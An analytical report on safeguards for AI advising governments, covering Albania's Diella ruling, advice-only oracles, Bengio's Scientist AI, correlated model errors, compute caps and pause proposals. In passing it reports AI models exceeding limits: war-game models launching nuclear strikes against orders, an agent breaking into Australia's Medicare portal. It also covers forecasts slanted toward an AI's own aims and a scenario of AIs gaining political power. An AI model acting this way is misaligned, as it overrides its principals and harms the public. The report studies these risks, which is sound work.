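Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act ban a use of AI, whoever makes the decision. Two also leave a judgement to people. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of a suspect if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A court or independent authority must approve each use of live identification, normally beforehand, and no one may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the system's output alone. Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest maximum fines, but each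 member state decides how far these apply to its own public bodies. Article 5 does not reserve the writing of laws or budgets for people.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Dawn reported that it would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". The government had launched Diella in January as a virtual assistant on its online services portal, and said it had handled 972,000 interactions by September.

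Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September, were more modest, giving Rama responsibility for setting up and running a virtual minister of AI. The Albanian Government's cabinet list includes this responsibility beside his name and has no separate entry for Diella, although another government page calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Rama later said "Diella does not make decisions", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*.

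Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party challenged parts of both decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor the law, and upset the separation of powers. The court dismissed the case by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

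The court did not rule on the merits. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the court considered the disputed provisions to be addressed to the prime minister alone, whereas the deputies had used a procedure for challenging general rules. A fifth of the deputies also could not bring a dispute over the powers of state bodies, because they had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers.

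On the remaining question, whether Diella was eligible to be a minister, the court answered that the decrees had not appointed it as one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Diella is a program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own, so the rules on who may hold office do not apply to it. This is logical but circular in effect, because if an AI cannot be a minister, then no decree about an AI appoints a minister, and the court has no appointment to examine.

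The majority nevertheless set out principles for later cases. Public powers belong to the bodies and officials given them by the constitution and the law, and using a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" those powers. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the court also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. Responsibility always stays with the official who holds the power. One judge agreed with the dismissal but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the provisions were not general rules.

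Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and wanted the court to decide the case on its merits and strike the provisions down. In their view, a minister must be a natural person, because someone has to bear political and legal responsibility for the decisions. They also said that Diella's title of minister conflicts with the law on how the government is organised, so it is not only a matter of image.

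The court did not approve the appointment, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses, though some coverage could leave that impression. In practice, the arrangement remains in force, Tv Klan reports in *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026). The dissenters have the better argument about the title, because a government that tells citizens a program is a minister misleads them about whom to blame. But a victory for the dissenters would have changed little about tenders, because Rama could have dropped the title and kept the software.

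It remains unclear what the software does. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, officials had barely finished drafting its technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating the state agency that built Diella over claims that its leaders rigged other tenders for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's own development was not among those tenders. The allegations are still relevant to the promise of incorruptible procurement, because whoever controls the program can decide which bids it favours. In November, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand.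 Such a check would help them more than a ruling on who may be called a minister.

### The argument from legitimacy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that "algocracy", his word for government that relies on algorithms to structure or make its decisions, threatens political legitimacy. He holds that people must be able to take part in the procedures that govern them and to understand those procedures. Algorithms too complex for people to follow reduce their ability to do either. Even if algorithms made better decisions, he argues, that would not repair the loss of legitimacy. He draws on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing more than others does not give anyone the right to rule them.

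Danaher does not think reserving decisions for people is an easy solution, and his conclusion is rather pessimistic. Refusing to use the algorithms means losing their benefits, and adding human reviewers may not make the process understandable again.

His requirement of understanding seems too strict. Few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, yet many accept its authority because their parliament can change the bank's mandate. A weaker requirement fits that case better, namely that whoever holds power must give reasons to the people they rule and be removable by them. Although an AI has no seat to lose, voters can remove the politicians who gave it a task. Under this requirement, parliament could legitimately let an AI adjust a fuel subsidy every week, provided that parliament could really take the task back. It could not legitimately hand over the power to decide which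 tasks the AI gets. It also could not hand over choices about who should bear a cost, because authority over those choices comes only from the people affected.

The argument also doesn't support a rule that merely requires a human to decide, because such a rule does nothing to make that person accountable. It would allow a dictator to decide, for example. Even in a democracy, the US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and voters could judge the order only afterwards, if at all.

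On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). Unlike an argument from consent, his argument from responsibility applies even if the public would gladly vote to hand such decisions over. It shares a weakness with the Albanian judgment, though, since the responsible person may only be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Oversight also requires less than reserving decisions for people, because a reviewer who approves an AI's decisions is providing oversight. The pope said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to apply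 them are missing.

### The cost of refusing a better decision-maker

The argument against reserving decisions for people is that they may decide worse than an AI would, and others suffer as a result. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds power over them. He was writing about ignorant voters, but the same reasoning applies to a health minister who prefers their own judgement to an AI's better one. A patient who dies because of that choice has a serious complaint, and the fact that a human made the decision does not answer it.

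The size of the loss depends on how often the minister disregards the AI. Take *N* decisions a year, on which the AI is right with probability *a* and the minister alone with probability *h*, and let each mistake cost *L* lives. If the minister gives way in a share *d* of their disagreements, with no skill at picking which, then:

yearly cost of reserving the decisions = (1 − *d*) × (*a* − *h*) × *N* × *L*

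With 20 decisions a year, 100 lives lost per mistake, and the accuracy rates of 95 and 80 per cent used earlier, a minister who never listens to the AI loses 300 more lives a year than one who always gives way to it. A minister who gives way seven times in ten loses 90 more. The argument is therefore strong against banning AI advice and much weaker against reserving the final decision. Unfortunately, the protection from reserving the decision shrinks in the same proportion as the extra deaths, so a minister who always gives way holds the decision in name only.

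The calculation also assumes that somebody knows *a*. For frequent decisions with measurable results, such as which patients a screening service should call first, a ministry can estimate it by comparing predictions with outcomes. No such record exists for nuclear war, and simulations are a poor substitute. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders, and all of them tended to escalate. In a 2025 study of 12 later models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. Those models are now old and the wars were imaginary, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems. But even if a newer model behaved perfectly in the same games, that would not show that it could be trusted in a real crisis.

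The case for reserving a decision for people is therefore strongest when the decision is rare, irreversible or a matter of values, and weakest when it is frequent and easy to score. The UAE comes close to reversing this. Its rule bars AI agents from deciding about one person's livelihood, while an AI advises the cabinet on matters that affect everyone's livelihood.

### When advice settles the outcome

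These rules all govern who signs a decision. If an AI chose the options, wrote the forecasts and recommended a course, a minister can follow every rule described above without affecting the result. To prevent this, a rule has to reserve for people some of the work that comes before the signature.

One remedy is to bar AI from a particular stage of a decision. The law could require judges to decide before they see the AI's answer, as some designs for human review do. For nuclear warnings, a person could assess the sensor data before seeing the AI's interpretation, if the few minutes available allow it. Ministers could hold their last discussion of a bill without devices or AI-written papers. Such a ban suits a few people in one room for a short time. A ban on advice that officials could consult on their phones all week would be much harder to enforce, since some jurors research their case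 online even though courts forbid it. Keeping AI out of the final meeting also achieves little if it has already shaped what everyone in the room believes.

For budgets and laws, requiring people to set the options looks more useful. Ministry staff would list the ways to close the deficit before giving the AI the question. The AI could add to the list and estimate the costs, but only a person could remove an option. This addresses the problem of the thirty-seven options that the finance minister never saw. It takes staff time but keeps their skills in practice. A slanted forecast could still make a good option look ruinous.

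People can also decide how to weigh competing goals before they see the AI's forecasts. Suppose a minister decides that saving an extra €1 billion would justify taking at most €150 a year from the average pensioner. The AI then reports that one plan saves €4 billion and costs the average pensioner €300 a year, while another saves €3 billion and costs €100. The larger plan takes €200 more for its extra billion, so the minister chooses the smaller one. The minister should not tell the AI about the €150 limit, since a system with an aim of its own could adjust its forecasts so that the plan it favours falls just within it. Many ministers would resist committing themselves this way, because a vague priority is easier to defend than a number.

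A government could instead extend the reasoning of the EU's credit-score ruling to reserved decisions, so that officials who almost always follow the AI would breach the reservation. The Albanian court's statement that a tool cannot "replace" a public power could support such a rule, although the court gave no test for replacement. But frequent agreement alone does not prove deference. In the earlier example, an official and an AI with independent errors agreed 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would agree on twenty decisions out of twenty less than 1 per cent of the time, so such a run would justify an investigation. Officials who share information with the AI would be expected to agree with it more often, so the ministry would have to measure the expected rate by having officials record their own views before seeing the AI's.

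A bar on AI advice makes most sense for a trial or a nuclear alert, and human-made options and priorities for a budget. But both remedies give up the main practical advantage of a reservation, which is that outsiders can easily check it. Anyone can see who signed a budget, but an auditor needs dated records from inside the ministry to learn who first thought of an option, or whether the minister set the €150 limit before reading the forecasts.

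## Limits on the AI's own role and capability

Some safeguards restrict the AI itself, regardless of who holds the office it serves, because it is easier to establish what an AI was able to do than how far a minister relied on its advice. For example, an engineer can check whether the AI had the password to the payments system, and a regulator can estimate how much computing power went into training it. These safeguards range from letting the AI give advice but take no action to stopping anyone from building it.

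### Advice without action

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

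An advice-only rule prevents delegation and would also prevent some accidents. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was only doing research, but it could send requests to outside websites. An AI limited to the documents that staff give it could not have broken in.

Without any other country's agreement, a government can keep its own AI advisers from acting by withholding passwords, spending authority and internet access. These limits still work at home if a neighbouring country lets its AI agents act, though officials may feel pressure to match that country's speed. Giving in would be easy, because connecting an adviser to other software turns it into an agent. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, recommends passive oracles in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), but he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that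 people can't easily make autonomous.

### An adviser with no stake in the outcome

Withholding passwords from an AI does not change the goals it already has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. One part of it generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could help researchers, or block another AI's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the work, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million.

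*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the current version of the predictor. Software first rewrites the training text, so that "the dam is safe" becomes a record that a particular engineer said so on a particular date. The predictor must then explain why the engineer said it, and one possible explanation is that the dam is safe. This is meant to teach it to judge whether claims are true instead of imitating the people who make them. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers, so training does not directly teach it to prefer one outcome to another. A separate check withholds any answer that the predictor forecasts would cause too much harm.

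Bengio and his co-authors prove a limit on the risk that remains:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio's team argues that *R* is tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training never rewards harm. The guarantee depends on those two arguments. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the design will have the same alignment failures as agents. The team also specifies what the rewriting software must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it.

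Even if its assumptions hold, the proof covers only goals that arise by accident inside the predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes, training data that someone has deliberately skewed, or misuse by the owner. A developer that wanted to favour one contractor could still do so. The predictor returns probabilities, so a ministry that wanted a one-page brief would need more software to propose options and write the text, and the proof does not cover that software either.

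### How an accurate forecast can steer

An AI adviser with no power to act can still change events, because people react to what it tells them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10 per cent, they hold back and the forecast proves correct, but if it announces 90 per cent, they invest and that forecast also proves correct. The oracle cannot choose between the two answers on accuracy alone, yet its choice decides the company's future. The same problem arises when a finance ministry asks how likely investors are to keep lending to it.

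Researchers have proposed three remedies. The 2025 Scientist AI paper suggested forecasting as if the answer would have no effect on the world. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world as soon as anyone reads the answer. The 2026 design predicts the effect of each possible announcement, then picks among the self-fulfilling ones by explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. In a version that treats all self-fulfilling answers equally, the founder's range would have to span at least 10 to 90 per cent, and she would learn very little from it.

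Auditable rules look more useful to a government, although whoever writes them gains some influence over events. None of the three remedies deals with ordinary persuasion or options the adviser leaves out. The chatbots in the political persuasion experiments described earlier changed people's minds even though they could only talk.

### Several advisers instead of one

A ministry can also consult several AIs from different developers, so that a fault in one shows up as a disagreement with the others. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the ministry follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong whenever two or three of them are wrong:

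3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

Now suppose that all three make the same mistake on 4 per cent of questions, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty statistics. To be wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, each must then err separately on about 1.04 per cent of the remaining questions:

0.04 + 0.96 × (3 × 0.0104² × 0.9896 + 0.0104³) ≈ 4.0 per cent

The second and third advisers reduce the error rate only from 5 to 4 per cent, and adding more would never bring it below 4. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a more general kind of correlation. The ministry would also get less warning, because advisers with the shared error would disagree on only 3 per cent of questions, compared with about 14 per cent if their errors were independent.

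Several recent studies have measured how often real models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known link, did so 99.9 per cent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

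Results from 2026 are no more encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weak models explain only part of the shortfall. Given the models' average accuracy of about 75 per cent, a majority of 15 with independent errors would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Some of the shared errors arose because a few questions were flawed or relied on documents that the models had not seen.

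Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 random guessers choosing among four options would include a correct guess 98.7 per cent of the time. A minister who reads 15 opinions, one of them correct, still has to work out which one.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, estimated that seven older models together were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. A simple vote among the seven was 88.6 per cent accurate, compared with 95.3 per cent for the best single model. When the researchers weighted each model by its record on similar questions, accuracy rose to 96.2 per cent. A ministry could weight models this way for routine forecasts, which it can check later, but it will rarely have such a record for major decisions.

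Choosing dissimilar models helps to some extent. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in pairs, using a compression program to measure how much their writing had in common. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that the errors of different models in a committee overlapped little enough for voting to work in practice.

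Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 1,586 decisions drawn from cancer treatment guidelines. For 35.7 per cent of the decisions, no model gave the right answer. These failures were concentrated where a model had to choose which guideline applied before reasoning within it. A similar weakness in models advising governments would be hard to notice, because every model might treat a housing shortage as a problem of interest rates and disagree only about the right rate.

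Consulting several AI models protects much better against a dishonest supplier than against a mistake the models share. If one developer has secretly instructed its model to favour a contractor, two models without that bias can outvote it. A government can require several suppliers through its own purchasing rules, whatever other countries do. However, a country without its own AI industry could lose access to suppliers if the countries where they are based restricted exports.

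### AIs as members of society

A 2022 article in *AI & Society* proposed controlling AGI democratically, with AI systems as represented members of society. An AI could then argue openly for its interests but would have to accept the outcome, as citizens do. If AIs turn out to have interests of their own, having a lawful way to pursue those interests might make them less likely to do so covertly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends that governments start designing rules on the rights of digital beings before AGI arrives.

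Giving AIs the vote would be difficult because a company can copy an AI in minutes. In a country with 50 million human voters, a developer that ran 51 million copies would control a majority. Copies of one model would also tend to vote the same way. An electoral commission would have to decide whether a thousand copies count as a thousand voters or one, and what happens to their vote when the developer updates them.

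Giving AIs a fixed share of seats stops them from outnumbering the human members but doesn't keep their power small. Suppose AIs hold 10 seats in a parliament of 100 and always vote together. A bill needs 51 votes, so it needs 41 of the 90 human members if the AIs support it and 51 if they oppose it. The AIs decide every vote in which 41 to 50 human members are in favour. Letting AIs speak without voting would prevent this, but it would still give them an official platform for persuasion, which they are already good at.

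*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which political representation for AIs ends badly. AIs first advise politicians who all but promise to approve whatever the AI suggests. The economy improves, some countries grant AIs legal rights, and AIs then win office themselves. Eventually people become a minority of constituents and are outvoted on protecting farmland and clean air. The scenario is meant to show that this path is possible, without estimating how likely it is. However, politicians could begin relying on AI advice in this way without any change in the law, and it would look like ordinary deference.

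Each country would have to enforce its own limits on AI representation, through its constitution and electoral authorities. A country that refused to represent AIs at all would lose little control over its own decisions. But if a country gave AIs votes without a cap, its neighbours might have to negotiate with a government that the AIs' developer had in effect chosen. The American states that deny AI legal personhood have ruled out such votes for now.

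In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) doubt that good design alone can keep an AGI in a limited role. If an AGI governs better than people do, they expect governments to give it tasks, then let it choose the tasks, and finally let it set priorities. They think using some AGIs to control others is inadequate, because institutions run by people must have control. They say democracies should first decide whether they want AGI at all.

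### Caps on computing power

Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power available to any AI. A model and its output could use at most 10^27 operations in total, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53, and the model could run at no more than 10^20 operations per second. Both limits could change as evidence accumulates.

The chips could help enforce the caps. Each one could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. A chip could also require a new licence after a set amount of work, so that a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next licence. Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the signal's source. Enforcement is feasible because production depends on very few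 companies. One firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

Aguirre admits that the caps would weaken over time. As methods improve, developers need less computing power for the same result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, for language models, the amount needed falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a cap of 10^27 operations would permit a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations when the cap began. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and would eventually be regulating quite ordinary computers.

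He also accepts that the caps mainly target superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and would probably not prevent a disruptive AGI unless set very low. For AGI he relies more on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even without proof that they were careless. It would apply to AIs that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, all three together, but a developer could get an exemption by showing that its AI was passive. The finance minister's AI adviser only writes briefs, so it might well qualify for that exemption.

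### Pauses and waiting periods

Other proposals concern how fast AI should be developed, or how far. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

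On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants risk assessments before training, independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators working inside companies. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend this wait. It also reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

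A wait of two or three months could matter for political advice because models now help to train other models. The owl experiment described earlier showed that one model can pass on a preference to another through data that look harmless. The wait would give testers a chance to find a slant before the next model acquired it. It would not change how much influence existing models have over ministers.

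| Proposal | Who must enforce it | If one country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's computing caps | National regulators and chip companies, after the US and China each decide to stop and then agree on verification | Others can withhold chips, unless the country makes its own |
| 2025 statement on superintelligence | National governments, since the statement creates no enforcement body | That country can continue, and others may abandon the ban |
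| 2026 employees' letter | The US government and its international partners | Developers there can keep setting the pace |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | A US agency, under a law passed by Congress | American developers lose part of their lead |

That loss can be roughly estimated. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company finished two major models a year, the waits would add up to four to six months. The real delay would be shorter because staff and older models could keep working, but American companies would still lose a significant part of their lead if Chinese ones refused to wait. This is one reason Amodei opposes a general pause. He says authoritarian states must not be the first to build the most powerful AI.

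### Who gains from the limits

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks had made the case at greater length in a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down whenever they like. In his view, product liability already gives them reason to be careful, and they want outside evaluators to police competitors who are not even at the frontier. He also thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

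Anthropic's delay shows that a company can act alone, as Sacks argues, but a company that does so can lose ground to rivals. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so it is no longer obvious that two companies set the pace. Companies also have little financial freedom to stop. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which it could not cancel. A legally required wait for every American developer would at least prevent domestic rivals from profiting when one of them slows down.

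The charge of regulatory capture applies more to some parts of Amodei's plan than to others. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leading companies. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would instead hold back the leaders while others caught up. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by limiting the waiting period to those models and having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

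Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it, Freedom Bunker also reports. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a similar danger, that officials with that power could favour obedient models. Courts could review each decision to block a model, but a judge would need technical help to do so within 90 days.

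Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would remove the need to judge each new model, but officials would still have to define superintelligence and tell in advance whether a system would qualify. If only the United States banned it, American developers would stop while others continued. The ban would also not cover an AGI that outperforms a minister's staff but falls short of superintelligence.

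## Weighing the options against one another

No safeguard described so far covers every way an AI could shape a government's decisions, so a government has to combine several. Seven criteria help it choose:

- Routes covered: a warning may help a minister resist an argument, but it cannot restore an option that the AI left out.
- Strength of evidence: a government that trusts an untested safeguard may stop looking for a better one.
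- Benefits forgone: limiting a good adviser has a cost, which in a health ministry can include lives.
- Durability as AI improves: a safeguard that works only on today's models may fail when people need it most.
- Enforceability under rivalry: states and companies that fear losing ground to rivals have a reason to drop a safeguard.
- Reversibility: some safeguards will prove mistaken, and governments need to be able to withdraw them.
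- Who gains power: a safeguard that takes influence away from an AI gives it to someone else, who may also misuse it.

The entries below are rough judgements from the evidence discussed earlier.

| Safeguard | Routes covered | Evidence | Benefits forgone | As AI improves | Under rivalry | Undoing it | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and education | Persuasion, some deference | Many experiments, mixed results | Small, unless people also reject good advice | Probably weaker | Easy to keep | Easy | The public, and whoever writes the warnings |
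| Answerable officials | Delegation, deference | Real scandals, with late remedies | Staff time | Weaker, as following the AI looks more reasonable | Easy to keep | Easy | Parliaments, courts, auditors |
| Answerable developers | Slanted persuasion and briefings | New laws, few cases, small experiments | Slower releases | Uncertain, as models learn to recognise tests | Hard for countries without their own developers | Fairly easy | Regulators, perhaps large developers |
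| Human review | Delegation, deference | Many experiments, mostly discouraging | Time, and good advice wrongly rejected | Disputed | Under pressure where speed matters | Easy | Reviewing officials |
| Reserved decisions | Delegation | Laws and arguments, few tests | Disputed | Holds on paper | Good at home, poor for weapons | Easy, unless in a constitution or treaty | Office-holders |
| Advice-only rule | Delegation | Mostly engineering logic | Fast automated action | Holds for actions, not persuasion | Under pressure where speed matters | Too easy | Officials who act on the advice |
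| Several suppliers | Slanted briefings, dependence on one firm | Good measurements of shared errors | Money | Weaker against errors, which better models share more often | Easy if suppliers are available | Easy | Ministries, at suppliers' expense |
| Caps and waiting periods | All, but only for future models | Forecasts and arguments | Possibly very large | Caps erode unless regulators lower them | Disputed | Disputed | Enforcing governments, perhaps leading firms |

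None of these safeguards deals well with general dependence on AI. Buying from several suppliers protects a ministry from depending on one firm, but the ministry may still be unable to write a budget without AI. It can avoid that only by employing people who can do the work without AI and having them do so from time to time, which costs money every year and has no visible benefit until something goes wrong.

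An advice-only rule is arguably too easy to undo, since an official can lift it in minutes by connecting the AI adviser to another system. This lets a government correct a mistake quickly, but it also lets a government drop the safeguard when it becomes inconvenient.

### Where the ratings are disputed

As AI improves, human review becomes a weaker check on its accuracy, but it weakens less as a check on an AI or owner pursuing its own aims. A minister who forecasts less well than the AI can still refuse to give a railway contract to the company that supplies the AI, provided the minister knows about the connection.

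Reserving a decision for people reduces accuracy only if the decision has a correct answer. Many decisions combine a forecast with a choice between values, which is a reason to separate the two before deciding who should handle each part.

Supporters of a cap on computing power can argue that a government can lift it later, whereas nobody can uninvent an AGI. Opponents can reply that a country that falls behind may never catch up, even if it lifts the cap. Both could be right, and much depends on whether rivals stop too.

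In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that rivalry of this kind is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes the rivalry look hopeless. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

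A simple version of the game shows when slowing down makes sense. Let *S* be the value of a shared slowdown, *H* the value of racing, and *p* the chance that the rival slows down too. A side that slows down alone gets nothing. Then:

slowing down is the better choice when *p* × *S* > *H*, or *p* > *H*/*S*

If a shared slowdown is worth 10 and racing is worth 6, a government should slow down once it is more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will. Inspections that raised its confidence from 50 to 70 per cent would change its decision. But if it values a lead more than a shared slowdown, no degree of confidence in its rival would justify slowing down.

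The essay assumes, without proving it, that leaders prefer the shared slowdown. Some leaders of AI companies have said they do, but governments that see AI as a military asset may not. Landemore and Tang are more persuasive about inspection. They point out that evaluators who are invited in by a company and judge it by its own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

### What experts have recommended

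Experts have rated many of these measures, although the surveys mostly concern developers. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 practices, and 51 responded. On average, 85.2 per cent agreed with each practice. Outside audits of models and risk assessments before release each had 98 per cent agreement.

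Respondents approved of almost everything on the list, so it gives a government little help in choosing. The least popular items are more informative, because several would restrain competition. Notifying other laboratories had the lowest average support, and avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2 per cent. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the list more strongly than academics did, so company staff did not see it as an attack on their employers.

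For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues approached 303 experts and received answers from 76. These respondents rated 27 measures against four risks, including harm to democratic processes, and then picked their ten favourites. Three measures did best in both the ratings and the picks: incident reporting and security information sharing (which 70 to 91 per cent thought would be effective, depending on the risk), risk assessments before release (70 to 86 per cent) and outside audits (62 to 87 per cent).

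Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This isolates a measure's potential but leaves out the difficulty of enforcement, which is where many of these safeguards fail. If an audit would halve a risk under ideal conditions, and those conditions hold one time in five, it cuts the risk by only a tenth. Only 7.9 per cent of respondents worked in industry, so the survey also provides little evidence of what companies would find hard to do.

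For AGI specifically, The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 229 people in late 2023. The most popular design feature for a licensing system was the ability to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, which 70 per cent rated 9 or 10 out of 10. Support for the five models of global governance was much lower. Only 51 per cent gave a high rating for effectiveness to the best of them, in which a body of governments, businesses and others would work with narrower AI systems. One respondent warned that turning off an AGI could itself be destructive and suggested switching off parts of it instead. Switching off an AI would also be destructive in a finance ministry that cannot work without it.

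The most recent large survey rates risks rather than individual safeguards. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Each expert estimated the chance that risks in their own field would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both on current trends and with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy.

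| Risk | Chance on current trends | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

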